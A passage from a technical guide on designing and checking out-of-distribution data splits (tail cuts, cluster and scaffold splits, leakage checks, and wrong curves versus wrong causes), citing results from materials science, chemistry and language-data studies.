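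- Extrapolation: train on the cells where both factors are 7 or less, and test on the rest.
- Interpolation: remove every cell in which either factor is 3, 6 or 9, train on what remains, and test on the removed cells.
- Composition: hold out the corner where both factors exceed 5.

| Split | Training cells | Test cells | Values missing from training | Average distance from a test cell to the nearest training cell | Largest such distance |
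|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 49 | 51 | 8, 9 and 10 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Interpolation | 49 | 51 | 3, 6 and 9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Composition | 75 | 25 | None | 2.2 | 5.0 |

The extrapolation and interpolation splits are the same size, but interpolation is usually much easier. If the true relation is smooth, a straight line between neighbouring training values closely approximates the values held out between them. In the extrapolation split, the model has to continue its curve past the last training value. In the composition split, every value of both factors appears in training, yet the test cells are on average as far from the training cells as in the extrapolation split. An analyst therefore can't tell which kind of gap a split contains from distance alone.

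For comparison, 49 training cells drawn at random would include every value of both factors about 69 times out of 70.

Of the 51 cells in the extrapolation test set, 42 have only one factor out of range and 9 have both, so it makes sense to score the two groups separately. Schott and colleagues ran a version of this test with only one factor out of range at a time. The models still predicted the other factors from the image about as accurately as on a random split, so most of the error came from the out-of-range factor.

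Their results also depended on the images. On photographs of real objects attached to a robotic finger, scores fell sharply under all three rules. On simple computer-drawn rooms, the models largely succeeded at interpolation and composition but not at extrapolation. As a control, the researchers gave a model the true factors, reordered and with some signs flipped, and it generalised almost perfectly. A control like this is useful for any split because it shows that at least one model can pass.

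Real columns seldom form a tidy grid. To make an interpolation split, an analyst can hold out a band of a continuous column, such as everything between the 40th and 50th percentiles. A common mistake is to make the band so narrow that its rows still have close neighbours on both sides, which makes the test little harder than a random split. For a composition split, the analyst can cut two columns at their medians and hold out one of the four corners. If the columns are correlated, the corners will differ in size. When tall objects are usually large, for example, the tall-and-large corner contains far more than a quarter of the rows, while the tall-and-small corner is nearly empty and may consist mostly of unusual objects. Neither method suits a factor without a natural order, such as shape, and Schott and colleagues did not cut such factors.

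### Cutting off a tail

The simplest rule needs one ordered column and the share of rows to hold out:

1. Find the value that the chosen share of rows exceeds, for example the 90th percentile for a share of 10%.
2. Put the rows above that value on the held-out side and the others in training. Tied rows must all go to the same side, or the supports will overlap.
3. Train on one side and test on the other.
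4. Repeat with the lowest values held out instead of the highest.

Holding out the tail of an input variable tests functional extrapolation, the use of a fitted curve at input values outside those it was fitted on. The usual problem is that recording errors collect in the tail, and if the score uses squared error, one extreme row can dominate it. The median error, or a plot of the errors against the split variable, will show whether that has happened.

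Søgaard and colleagues used a tail cut on language data. They held out roughly the longest 10% of sentences, so every test sentence was longer than any sentence in training.

### Holding out a distant region

An analyst who doesn't know which column matters can look for a test set that differs from the training set across all columns at once. Søgaard and colleagues measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Finding the test set that maximises it is computationally intractable, so they use an approximation:

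1. Represent each sentence as a point, that is, a list of numbers.
2. Build a ball tree, an index that lets a program find a point's neighbours quickly, using the Wasserstein distance between points.
3. Pick one point at random as the centre of the test set.
4. Take its *k* nearest neighbours as the test set, where *k* is the desired size, and use the rest for training and validation.
5. Repeat with new centres and average the scores. They did this five times.

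The usual problem with this procedure is that step 3 removes a compact region without ensuring that it is far from the other data. On the grid, a centre at (5, 5) with *k* = 25 removes the block from 3 to 7 on both axes, which is surrounded by training cells. A centre at (10, 10) removes almost the same corner as the composition split. Averaging scores over centres mixes these two kinds of test, so it is better to keep the separate scores as well.

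Søgaard and colleagues compared random splits, the length cut and the distant-region split with new samples, which were similar texts from another source or a later date that a user would expect the model to handle. The table gives the share of a simple baseline's errors that each model removed. The baseline copies the input sentence for headlines and guesses at random for the other tasks.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Distant region | New samples |
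|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples for all six tasks, and also for a seventh, predicting how much correction a translation needs. The distant-region split's results were closest overall to those on the new samples, with a mean squared difference of 0.011, compared with 0.015 for the length cut and 0.030 for random splits. It still overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks.

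The choice of test data also changed which version of the part-of-speech model scored higher. The version without the final layer scored lower than the full model on random splits (0.952 against 0.962) but slightly higher on the new sample (0.930 against 0.927).

Søgaard and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that reweighting or reselecting the rows of one dataset cannot reproduce the difference between datasets. This fits the distinction between selection and intervention, since a new newspaper may have writing habits that no selection of rows from the old one will contain.

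### Several columns and both tails

On emoji prediction and news classification, the models did better on the longest sentences than on random ones, presumably because longer texts contain more clues. An analyst who had tested only the longest sentences would have concluded that length was no problem, but the shortest sentences might have given the opposite result.

A model can also fail at the two ends of a column for different reasons. If rainfall rises steeply once cloud is thick enough, a straight line fitted to thin-cloud days misses the rise, whereas one fitted to thick-cloud days may predict negative rain on thin-cloud days. Holding out both ends at once takes one training run instead of two, but the average score can hide a failure at one end, so each end needs its own score.

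Using several columns matters even more for a causal question. In the chain example, the model that mixed X and Z passed a cut on X but failed a cut on Q, the other cause of Z. When we know where the columns sit in the causal graph, a model's pattern of passes and failures across them is much better evidence of whether it learned the mechanism than its score on any one column.

The analyst should cut one column at a time, because removing the top and bottom 10% of ten unrelated columns at once would leave only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the rows for training. The analyst should also list the cuts beforehand and report all of them, because the worst of twenty splits will make almost any model look bad. *Splytters* recommends using more than one kind of split and reporting a random split alongside them.

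### Leaving out clusters

In materials science, datasets often contain many close relatives of a few parent compounds, so on a random split a model can do well by looking up the nearest one. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018) proposed leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation as a remedy. It needs only a table of numerical inputs:

1. Put all the inputs on a common scale.
2. Shuffle the rows and group them with *k*-means, an algorithm that places *k* centres among the data and assigns each row to the nearest.
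3. Hold out one cluster, train on the others and predict the held-out cluster. Do this for every cluster.
4. Repeat for each *k* from 2 to 10, and report the median score and its spread.

Each full run trains a model on 54 different splits. For superconductors, the correlation between predicted and measured critical temperatures (on a log scale) fell from 0.87 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.30. For the fatigue strength of steel, it fell from 0.99 to 0.24. Both results are for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

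Meredig and colleagues included a control that deserves wider use, a model that returns the value of the nearest training row and so cannot extrapolate. It scored 0.50 on superconductors with whole clusters held out, better than the random forest. A score of 0.50 on that split is therefore not evidence that a model has learned what makes a material superconduct.

A low score also does not show that a model relied on a spurious pattern. When the copper-based superconductors were missing from training, the random forest predicted that one of the best known, yttrium barium copper oxide, would be worse than average. The remaining data may have contained no information about what makes that family special.

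Splitting by clusters of the inputs also calls for caution, because the inputs determine the cluster and a model that uses all of them already includes the split variable. A drop in test performance then points to the shape of the fitted curve or to a lack of data, and a model that mixes causes with symptoms can still pass the test.

*Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues, 2022) examines the method's practical faults. Cluster sizes can differ by orders of magnitude. If one of ten clusters contains 90% of the materials, leaving it out mostly measures how well the model learns from a tenth of the data. The clusters also depend on how the materials are described numerically and on the random starting centres, so other researchers can't reproduce a result unless the clusters are published.

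Their remedy is to pass each input *x* through exp(−*x*²) before clustering. This made the cluster sizes more even, and models trained on the resulting splits more often learned something usable. But it also distorts the distances between materials, and evenly sized clusters may not make chemical sense.

The method remains in use. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) applied it to a standard collection of materials datasets, along with test sets drawn from sparse regions. *Machine Learning for Electrode Materials* (2026) reports it alongside a split that puts part of every cluster in both the training and test sets. The method is also part of a commercial platform that Venetos, Brown and colleagues (2026) describe in *Citrine Informatics*. They work for the platform's maker, as did several of the method's inventors.

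### Scaffold splits

Chemists who predict the properties of drug-like molecules have their own version. Blopig's *Out-of-distribution generalisation and scaffold splitting in molecular property prediction* gives the usual recipe:

1. Reduce each molecule to its scaffold, which consists of its rings and the links between them, without side chains.
2. Group the molecules that share a scaffold.
3. Sort the groups from largest to smallest.
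4. Put whole groups into training, starting with the largest, until it has about 80% of the molecules. The remaining groups form the test set.

A scaffold split tests whether a model can predict the properties of molecules with an unfamiliar core. The added difficulty over a random split depends on the property. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), moving from a random to a scaffold split raised one model's error by 83% for the energy of dissolving in water, 38% for solubility and 4% for lipophilicity, the tendency to dissolve in fat. The study attributes the last, small rise to lipophilicity depending mainly on small local groups of atoms. Such groups can occur on any scaffold, so the training data probably represented the causes of lipophilicity well. In *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026),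 a scaffold split of HIV data lowered the baseline model's score only from 0.854 to 0.832 and left the ranking of methods almost unchanged.

Sorting the groups by size and filling the test set from the smallest can make the test chemistry rare as well as new. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) finds 1,102 scaffolds among 2,039 molecules, and 843 of those scaffolds occur only once. A 20% test set filled this way would consist entirely of molecules that share their scaffold with no other. This happened in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), where each of the 3,206 test molecules was the only one with its scaffold.

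Shuffling the groups before assigning them avoids this, but then the result depends on the shuffle. *Feature Space Selection* therefore used 200 shuffled splits. One isn't enough because results can vary widely between splits. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026), the share of rarer-class molecules for which a method's set of plausible answers included the right one ranged from 38% to 80% across ten such splits.

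A more basic fault of scaffold splits is that very similar molecules can have different scaffolds. Changing one atom in a ring creates a new scaffold but may leave the rest of the molecule unchanged. *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) rejects scaffold splits for this reason and uses Lo-Hi, which directly limits the similarity between the training and test sets.

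Scaffold splits are still routine in 2026, but researchers increasingly treat them as a minimum. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ranked scaffold groups by how far their physical and chemical properties lay from the typical molecule and how few neighbours they had, then held out the most remote and isolated groups. Across six tasks, the median rise in error was 87% over a scaffold split of the same proportions. No method was hardest on every task. Lo-Hi gave a harder test for one liver enzyme, and a third method, DataSAIL, gave a harder test for absorption in the gut.

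Their most striking result concerns whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. A neural network's score fell from 0.879 to 0.409, where guessing would score 0.5. More remote molecules were less likely to get through, but the network predicted with more confidence that they would. A second kind of network, which takes the molecule as input in the form of a graph of atoms, scored 0.659 on the same split, so the failure was partly due to the fitted model and not only to the data.

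### Whole groups and later dates

When the dataset already has meaningful groups, clustering is unnecessary. The analyst holds out each value of a group label in turn and reports a score for each. *MatFold* (Witman and Schindler, 2024) automates this for materials, with labels such as chemical composition, element and crystal symmetry. Other researchers can recreate the same split because it doesn't depend on a numerical description of the material.

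For a model that predicts the energy needed to remove an atom from a crystal, holding out all materials with a given element gave an error about 2.5 times that of a random split. Adding more training data reduced the error for new compositions but not for unseen elements. The usual problem with group splits is that a held-out group may still resemble the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) found in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* that most of their roughly 700 group hold-outs contained materials well covered by the training data.

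A date split needs a timestamp for each row. The analyst trains on rows from before a cut-off date and tests on later rows, which imitates how people will use the model. Søgaard and colleagues trained three headline-writing models and tested them on news from 2004. The score, which measures word overlap with the real headlines, was 0.413 after training on 1999–2003, 0.409 after training on a random half of 1994–2003, and 0.346 after training on 1994–1998. Copying the input sentence scored 0.302.

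One reason for the drop was that newspapers had increasingly switched from "U.S." to "US". Spelling is part of the mechanism that produces the target, the headline, so that mechanism had changed. Even a model that had learned the old mechanism perfectly would have lost points. This is the usual problem with date splits, since many things can change at once and the score doesn't separate their effects.

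### The size of each side

A larger test set gives a more precise score but leaves less data for training. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 independent test rows, and 1.3 points with 1,000. Rows from the same group are rarely independent, so a thousand patients from one held-out hospital still provide little evidence about hospitals in general.

Natural groups may leave the analyst little choice about the sizes of the training and test sets. *Stoichiometric cluster learning for few-shot property prediction of multi-ionic integrated energetic materials* (2026) covers 25 materials. Holding out those that contain perchlorate leaves 8 for training and 17 for testing, while holding out the nitrates leaves 21 and 4. A high error on the perchlorates could mean that eight training examples are too few. To check, the analyst can train the same model on random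 subsets of eight materials and test it on the rest. Only the error beyond that level is due to the missing group.

A label can also be too common to hold out. If 90% of the materials contain oxygen, holding out oxygen leaves only 10% for training. Witman and Schindler let the user set upper and lower limits on how common a held-out label can be, and materials whose label falls outside those limits always stay in training.

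### Class balance

With a yes-or-no target, a split can change how common each answer is, even if the analyst never looked at the answers. In the blood-brain data of Zheng and colleagues, 86% of the training molecules could enter the brain, but only 48% of the held-out molecules could. A model that had learned nothing and always answered "yes" would drop from 86% to 48% accuracy. The score of 0.409 measures only how well the model ranks molecules that enter the brain above those that don't, so this shift can't explain it.

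Splitting each class separately restores the balance but can damage the test. Suppose the analyst holds out the cloudiest 20% of rainy days and the cloudiest 20% of dry days. Rainy days are cloudier, so their threshold is higher. Between the two thresholds, all the rainy days are in the training set and all the dry days are in the test set. A model that has learned the training data correctly will predict rain for every test day in that range and be wrong each time.

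It is safer to choose whole clusters whose combined class proportions match those of the full dataset, because a row's inputs then still determine whether it goes in the training or test set. If no choice of clusters gives a good match, the analyst can accept the imbalance and use a score based on ranking.

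## Checking that the two sides differ and nothing leaks

A splitting rule that looks strict can still leave most held-out rows with many similar rows in the training set. Information about the held-out rows can also reach the model in other ways, which researchers call leakage. Either problem makes the test easier than it looks, and the analyst can't detect it from a high score, so they should check the split before interpreting any model's results.

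### Measuring the difference

The quickest check is to count, for each column, the held-out rows whose values lie outside the training range. This also shows which other columns shifted with the split variable. For example, holding out the tallest patients may put some weights out of range too. But the check can't detect a gap within the training range or a combination of values missing from the training data.

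Measuring the distance from each held-out row to its nearest training row can show both whether the two sides differ and whether anything leaks. The analyst first puts the columns on a common scale. The distances mean little by themselves, so the analyst compares them with those from a random split that has the same number of training rows. The main weakness is that every column counts equally. Two random rows with 100 unrelated columns, each with variance 1, are typically about 14.1 apart. Moving one row by three standard deviations in a single column, a large shift, raises the typical distance only to about 14.5, even if that column is the one that matters.

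Two other measures compare the sides as whole distributions. The energy distance is

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where E stands for an average, X and X′ are random training rows, and Y and Y′ are random held-out rows. It is twice the average distance across the split, minus the average distance within each side, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a similarity *k* that falls from 1 towards 0 as two rows move apart:

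MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), and the result depends heavily on γ. If the training values are 0 and 1 and the held-out values are 3 and 4, MMD² is 1.36 for γ = 1 but only 0.02 for γ = 0.001. *MapPFN* (Sextro, Kłos and Dernbach, 2026) uses the measure to compare predicted cells with real ones, averaging it over five values of γ between 0.001 and 10.

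Neither measure tests whether the two sides' supports overlap. In the earlier example, where the two sides have opposite ratios of sunny to rainy days, the supports are the same, but the energy distance is 1.28 out of a possible 2 with sun coded as 0 and rain as 1.

The last check trains a classifier to tell the two sides apart. The analyst labels each row "training" or "held-out", fits the classifier to some of the rows and scores it on the others. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random held-out row as more likely to be held out than a random training row. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the classifier separates the sides perfectly. If the split variable is one of the columns, the AUC will be close to 1 by construction, so the check is worth repeating without that column to see how much the other columns differ. A high AUC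 doesn't show that the sides are far apart, because a tiny gap can give the same value as a wide one, and a low AUC may only mean that the classifier was too simple.

The three splits of the 10-by-10 grid described earlier show how these checks can give conflicting results. In all three, no cell appears in both the training and test sets.

| Check | Extrapolation | Interpolation | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
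| Test cells with a value outside the training range | 51 of 51 | 0 of 51 | 0 of 25 |
| AUC when the classifier ranks cells by the sum of the two factors | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Test cells outside the convex hull of the training cells | 51 of 51 | 0 of 51 | 15 of 25 |

The range check detects only the extrapolation split. The sum of the factors is nearly useless for detecting the interpolation split, where the missing values lie between training values. A decision tree could learn the rule behind each of the three splits and reach an AUC of 1 on every one.

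### Why the convex hull is a poor criterion

The convex hull in the last line of the table is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. A new point lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with no negative weights. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) proposes using the hull to tell interpolation from extrapolation, and uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether such weights exist.

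With few columns, this criterion can treat a real gap as covered. In the composition split, the cell (6, 6) counts as inside because it lies halfway between (5, 7) and (7, 5), although the training data contain no cell where both factors exceed 5.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) reports that as the number of columns grows, the chance of a new sample falling inside the convex hull of the training data goes to zero, unless the number of training samples grows exponentially. This is true even when the new sample comes from the same distribution as the training data. For example, even the exact centre of a symmetric bell-shaped distribution with 1,000 columns has only a 50% chance of lying inside the hull of 2,000 rows drawn at random from it.

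With many columns, a test row often falls outside the convex hull of the training rows, because it only has to be more extreme than all of them in at least one of many directions, including those that combine several columns. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) similarly argues that most of a high-dimensional distribution lies near its boundary, so even ordinary test data require extrapolation in this sense. The problem is worse when there are fewer rows than columns, because the hull then has no volume and a new point will almost certainly fall outside it.

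Real images behave the same way. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, found that every test image in several standard collections, including MNIST, lay outside the hull of the training images. This was still true when they replaced the pixels with the 64 numbers that a trained network computes in its last hidden layer. Nobody had chosen these test images to differ from the training images, so checking whether test data lies outside the hull can't distinguish a deliberate split from an ordinary one.

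The distance to the hull is more informative. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the test images' distance from the hull ranged from 1% to 27% of its diameter. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that real test images lie much closer to the hull than random points in the same space. The remaining distance still matters, because a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33% when Yousefzadeh and Mollick moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point on the hull.

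### Seven hundred tests that were mostly easy

Li and colleagues checked whether the hold-outs that materials scientists commonly use create a real gap between training and test data. They used three databases of computed crystal properties, with about 76,000, 146,000 and a million entries. In each test they held out every material that contained a given element, contained any element from a given period or group of the periodic table, or had a given type of crystal symmetry. They used three levels of symmetry and dropped any test with fewer than 200 held-out materials, which left over 700 tests. The models ranged from ensembles of decision trees to a graph neural network called ALIGNN and a language model that reads descriptions of crystals.

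The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a material forms from its elements. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the test average. On a random split of the middle-sized database, ALIGNN scored 0.996. When one element was missing from training, it scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and a simpler tree model did so in 68%. When one of the finest symmetry classes was missing, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 every time. The main failures came from holding out hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen.

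To explain these results, the researchers compressed each model's numerical description of the materials into a two-dimensional map. They then estimated the density of training data around each held-out material on the map, and counted the material as covered if that density was above 0.001.

| Held-out materials | Covered by training data |
|---|---|
| Containing an element from the fifth period | 93% |
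| Containing five or more elements | 92% |
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% |

These are selected examples, but they fit the overall finding that the training data covered most of the hold-outs well. Coverage also explained differences in performance within a single test. Among the oxygen compounds, R² was above 0.9 for those the training data covered and close to 0 for the rest.

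More training data had opposite effects on the two kinds of test. It steadily reduced the error on materials with five or more elements, a result that earlier work had presented as evidence of an emergent ability to generalise. For hydrogen compounds, however, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to a million structures raised the error fivefold. As a further check, an analyst can retrain on random fractions of the training data. If the held-out error doesn't fall as the training set grows, the missing information probably isn't in the training region.

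Coverage depends on how the data describe each material. Most of the models received properties such as an element's electronegativity or its place in the periodic table, so an element missing from training still closely resembled others that were included. The language model treated each element as a separate token, and it was the worst model in most of the tests with a missing element, despite doing well on a random split. The map is much more informative than the name of the missing element, but it is still a rough guide, because it reduces many dimensions to two and its density does not perfectly track the error.

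### Difference is not difficulty

A split can create a real gap between the two sides without affecting the model's performance. *Splytters*, from November 2026, measured this on five text-classification datasets. A fixed language model turned each text into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier trained on 70% of the texts predicted the category from that list. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. The table shows how many percentage points the score dropped compared with a random split, averaged over ten runs.

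| Split | TREC | SST-2 | AG News | CLINC-150 | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut where the two sides are least similar | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Texts far from the average | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Whole clusters | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Largest MMD | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Control: part of every cluster on both sides | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

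The largest drop was 36.1 points, on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need. The control in the bottom line changed the score by at most 0.5 points, as did a second control, a random split with the same class proportions on both sides. The large drops are therefore not just noise from redrawing the data.

The method behind the 36.1-point drop also produced the SST-2 film-review split mentioned earlier, which didn't lower accuracy at all despite an AUC of 0.995. Similarly, the "largest MMD" split lowered accuracy by no more than 5 points on any of these datasets, even though its algorithm searches for the division with the greatest MMD between the two sides.

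The reverse can happen too, because none of the checks on the inputs uses the target. The earlier split holds out the rows where a cue disagrees with the label, so the rule that follows the cue scores 0% on them. But if the cue is the only recorded predictor, it has the same distribution on both sides and the AUC is 0.5. If the cause is also recorded, the AUC rises to 0.90, but only for a classifier that uses the two columns jointly.

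An analyst therefore has to measure separately how much the two sides differ and how difficult the split is for a particular model. The difference can be measured from the rows without modelling the target. The difficulty is how far the model's score drops compared with a random split of the same size. If the sides differ greatly and the score doesn't drop, the model can handle that particular change, but this is little evidence that it can handle any other.

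A drop can have causes other than the gap, so it also needs checking. In a task of labelling small patches of photographs, holding out whole clusters cut the score by 52.3 points, but 70% of the object patches in the test set belonged to classes that were almost absent from training. In a task of predicting people's ages from photographs, one split lowered the correlation between predicted and true age by 46.8 points, partly because the test set covered a narrower range of ages. The average error in years, a fairer measure of the effect, rose by a factor of 1.47. The size of the drop also depends on the split's settings. For the method that starts from rows with a misleading cue, varying the number of clusters from 5 to 200 changed the drop by a median of 15.9 points across twelve datasets.

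### Near-duplicates across the split

Datasets often contain several examples from the same source, such as frames from one video or repeated visits by one patient. UrbanSound8K has 8,732 clips of city noise, but many are excerpts from the same recordings. A random split of the full set would put excerpts of one recording on both sides, and a model could do well by recognising the recording. The *Splytters* experiments kept one clip per recording, which left 1,297.

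Deliberate splits can leak too. An age cut at 75 separates two visits by the same patient if the patient turned 75 between them. A split by crystal symmetry can separate two almost identical crystals, because a slight distortion of a cubic crystal puts it in a different symmetry class. To reduce this leakage, Li and colleagues grouped crystals by structural resemblance and held out whole groups. ALIGNN still scored above 0.95 on all but one of these groups and 0.86 on the other, so near-duplicates were not the only reason for its success.

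Sorting the held-out rows by distance to their nearest training row and checking the closest pairs by hand can reveal a few duplicates that the average distance between the sides would miss. Once the analyst knows what links the pairs, they can keep each patient, recording or family on one side, which preserves more data than deleting all but one copy. The distance check can still miss duplicates whose numerical representations differ, such as a rotated photograph or a translated sentence.

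### Features chosen before the split

Leakage can also happen when no row appears twice. Suppose a dataset has ten training rows and ten test rows, with a yes-or-no target and 10,000 columns of coin flips. An analyst who picks the column that agrees best with the target across all 20 rows will usually find one that agrees on at least 18. That column will match about nine of the ten test rows, although it is noise. An analyst who uses only the training rows will find several columns that match all ten, but these will match only about five of the test rows.

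Leakage from selecting features on all the data is especially harmful in a test for mechanisms. The selection favours features that predict well on both sides of the split, which is what the held-out side is supposed to test. Learning a causal graph from the full dataset causes the same problem.

Two recent papers on gene experiments disclose such a step. In these experiments, researchers disable or activate a gene and record how active other genes become. MapPFN predicts the results of unseen experiments for a panel of 50 genes. In one of its two datasets, 27 of those genes are markers, chosen because their activity changes strongly in the experiments. Sextro and colleagues report that, in earlier versions of the paper, they chose the markers using all the experiments, including the held-out ones. They now choose the markers using only the training experiments of each split, and they average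 the results over five splits instead of reporting one.

*TempoBridge* (Han, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how populations of cells change over time or after a treatment. For the gene experiments, Han, Meng and colleagues selected the 5,000 most variable genes from the full dataset before splitting it, then added 41 genes that the experiments had targeted. This leak is probably milder than the one from choosing markers, because the selection does not compare held-out experiments with untreated cells. But a gene that varies only in a held-out experiment could still be selected because of that variation. All the models in the comparison used the same genes, so the leak is less likely to distort their ranking than their absolute errors.

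Tuning can leak information about the test set in a similar way. Li and colleagues chose each model's settings once, using a validation set drawn at random from the whole dataset, because repeating the search for 700 tests would have taken too much computation. Materials held out in a later test could therefore influence the settings. A few settings are unlikely to account for scores above 0.95 on most missing elements, but a smaller study could easily avoid the problem by repeating the search for each test without the held-out materials.

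### Pretraining on the held-out cases

Many models are pretrained on a large general dataset before they train on the analyst's data. Splitting the analyst's data does not control what the pretraining data contains.

Miao, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues (2026), in *VCLMU*, took unusual care to prevent the other kinds of leakage. They split the data by the gene each experiment targeted before doing any preprocessing that used the results, and they estimated the quantities for that preprocessing from training data only. They held out 25% of the targeted genes in each of six evaluation datasets. But the model had also gone through two stages of pretraining on collections covering more than 10 million cells. They state that these collections may include experiments from the test set, in another dataset or cell type.

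A good score on the held-out side therefore shows that the model can predict the effect of disrupting a gene in a new dataset, but not necessarily the effect of disrupting a gene it has never seen disrupted. The second stage of pretraining improved the model's ability to identify the most affected genes on five of the six datasets. This improvement could come from general biological knowledge, earlier exposure to the same experiments, or both. Scoring the held-out genes that appeared in pretraining separately from the rest would help distinguish these explanations. It would also make the comparison fairer, since some of the rival models trained only on each dataset's own training data.

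MapPFN avoids this problem because it was pretrained only on simulated gene networks. If a public model's training data are unknown, the safest option is to test it on data collected after it was trained.

### Checklist

1. Identify rows that share a patient, recording, family or other source, and keep each group on one side.
2. Make the split before selecting features, filling in missing values, learning a causal graph or tuning the model. Use only training rows for those steps.
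3. List what any pretrained component has learned from. Remove the held-out cases from pretraining if possible, or score the exposed and unexposed cases separately.
4. Count the held-out values outside the training range of each column, and look for gaps within the range.
5. Compare the distances to the nearest training row with those from random splits of the same size, and inspect the closest pairs.
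6. Compute the energy distance or MMD with its settings fixed in advance, and compare the result with the same random splits.
7. Train a flexible classifier to tell the sides apart, with and without the split variable, and report both AUCs.
8. Compare the classes and the spread of the target on the two sides.
9. Report each model's score on the deliberate split next to its score on a random split, and include a simple baseline such as copying the nearest training row.
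10. If two sensible ways of describing the data give different answers about coverage, report both.

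## Telling a wrong cause from a wrong curve

A model that uses the right cause can fail on the test set even when the training and test sets differ and no information leaks between them. The model has to extend its fitted curve into a region where it has no training data, and the curve may be wrong there. An analyst who treats every failure as a sign of a spurious pattern will discard real causes.

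### A straight line fitted to a squared curve

Suppose X causes Y, and Y = X² exactly. The training rows have X spread evenly between 0 and 3, and the best straight line through them is 3X − 1.5. Its root-mean-square error on the training range is 0.67, which looks small for a target that runs from 0 to 9. But at X = 4 the line predicts 10.5 when the true value is 16, an error of 5.5.

Suppose the dataset also records Z, an effect of Y that equals Y plus a little noise (standard deviation 0.1). The table gives typical errors when the held-out rows have X between 3 and 4.

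| Model | Training range (X from 0 to 3) | Held-out side (X from 3 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in X, the cause | 0.67 | 3.53 |
| Straight line in Z, the effect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Parabola in X | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy of the training row with the nearest X | 0.00 | 3.90 |

The straight line in X does little better than copying the nearest training row, while the straight line in Z passes easily. An analyst who compared just these two models would reject the only cause of Y and keep a variable that has no influence on it. The line in Z passes because Z's relationship to Y is linear over the whole range and selecting rows by X doesn't change it, but the model based on Z would fail if someone set Z by hand.

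The parabola's perfect score shows that the straight line failed because it was the wrong curve, not because X was the wrong cause. A plot of the line's training errors would also have given a warning, since the line is 1.5 too low at both ends of the training range and 0.75 too high in the middle. A more flexible model can fit the training range perfectly, and so give no such warning, yet still predict badly beyond it.

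### Why the training range does not fix the curve

A function could equal X² up to X = 3 and X² + 100(X − 3) after that. It would be continuous and match every training row in the example, but at X = 4 it would give 116 instead of 16. More rows with X below 3 would not distinguish it from X².

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove a general version of this. They suppose that the training data fully determine the causal function on the support of X, and that an intervention then moves X outside that support. If the true function can be any continuous function, then for any prediction rule and any number c, there is a causal model that produces exactly the same training data but makes the rule's worst-case error exceed the best achievable one by at least c. The theorem is about interventions, but a split that holds out a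 range of X has the same difficulty, because it also requires predicting the function where there are no training data.

Generalisation becomes possible under an assumption about shape: any two candidate functions that agree on the support must agree everywhere. Christiansen and colleagues also need the causal function to be identifiable on the support, and they restrict how the interventions may interact with hidden common causes. Under these conditions, the test data can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. They give two examples of suitable families:

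- Functions built from a fixed list of known terms, such as a + bX + cX², where the training data determine the coefficients.
- Smooth functions that continue in a straight line from the edge of the support, with the slope they have there.

An analyst who wrongly assumed that X² continues as a straight line beyond the edge of the training range at X = 3 would predict 9 + 6(X − 3). That gives 15 at X = 4, an error of 1, and 27 at X = 6, an error of 9. The training rows could not reveal the mistake, because the assumption only concerns values outside their range.

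A weaker assumption is that the slope never exceeds K. Two candidate functions that agree at the edge can then differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ beyond it. From this, Christiansen and colleagues derive a bound of 4K²δ² on the excess squared error, for interventions that remove the influence of hidden common causes on X. The bound is fairly loose. With a slope limit of 8, the steepest that X² gets before X = 4, the value at X = 4 could be anywhere from 1 to 17.

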